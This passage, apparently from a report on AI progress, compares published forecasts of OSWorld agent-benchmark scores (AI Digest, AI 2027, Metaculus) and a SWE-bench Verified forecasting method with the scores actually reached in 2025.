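Forecasts are another way to judge whether progress was sudden. If scores moved in large, unpredictable jumps, forecasts that extended earlier trends should have been far off. Three forecasts for OSWorld can be checked.

| Forecast | Made in | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey, median | Around the start of 2025 | 60% by the end of 2025 | 72.6% |
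| AI 2027 | April 2025 | 65% by mid-2025 | 45.2% in mid-July, about 70% on 3 October |
| Metaculus, median | June 2025 | 72.3% by the end of 2025 | 72.6% |

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, when Operator led OSWorld with 38%. The scenario forecast a score of 65% by mid-2025. Whether that was nearly right or clearly wrong depends on three choices. The first is what "mid-2025" means. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* found in mid-July that the best score was 20 points short, but an *AI 2027* co-author replied that the date meant the end of August. The second is which version of the test to use, since the forecast referred to the original OSWorld and the autumn scores come from the repaired one. The third is whether to count Agent S3's result, which used ten runs per task. If it counts, agents reached 65% about a month late. Claude Sonnet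 4.5 scored 61.4% at the end of September, slightly below the forecast.

Even on the generous reading, OSWorld scores took six months to rise by an amount that the scenario predicted would take five. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded all of its scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 and put overall progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

Forecasters in the AI Digest survey erred in the other direction. When they made their 352 forecasts for OSWorld, the best score was 24.5%. According to Epoch AI, the more cautious forecasters thought that OSWorld required skill with images, which language models lacked. Epoch AI thinks this argument is overstated, because agents can do much of OSWorld without the graphical interface, which reduces their need for vision.

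The survey also asked for 80% intervals, and 86% of the valid ones for OSWorld contained the final score. Most respondents therefore considered the result plausible, though many gave wide intervals. Epoch AI first recorded 66.3% as the year's best score and later changed it to 72.6%, so how far off the survey's forecast was depends on which results count.

The forecasting site Metaculus came closest. *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* (2024) shows a median forecast of 72.3% in June 2025, less than a percentage point from the outcome. Some of that accuracy must be luck, because only 11 people had taken part and half of the probability lay outside the range from 62.9% to 82.3%. Their forecasts also covered half a year less than those of the survey's respondents.

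Pimpale and colleagues tested a formal forecasting method, though not on any web benchmark. They predicted Chatbot Arena ratings from release dates, then benchmark scores from the ratings. In tests on past data from 38 models, the predictions for leading models were off by about 9.5 points, compared with 12.5 when scores were predicted directly from dates. For SWE-bench Verified, they forecast 87% by the start of 2026 with the best harnesses and 54% with a simple one. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, about 6 points below the higher forecast.

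The gap between their two forecasts is larger than any of these errors. In February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified in their simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one. A forecaster who predicted the model's ability perfectly but assumed the wrong harness could still have missed the score by 29 points.
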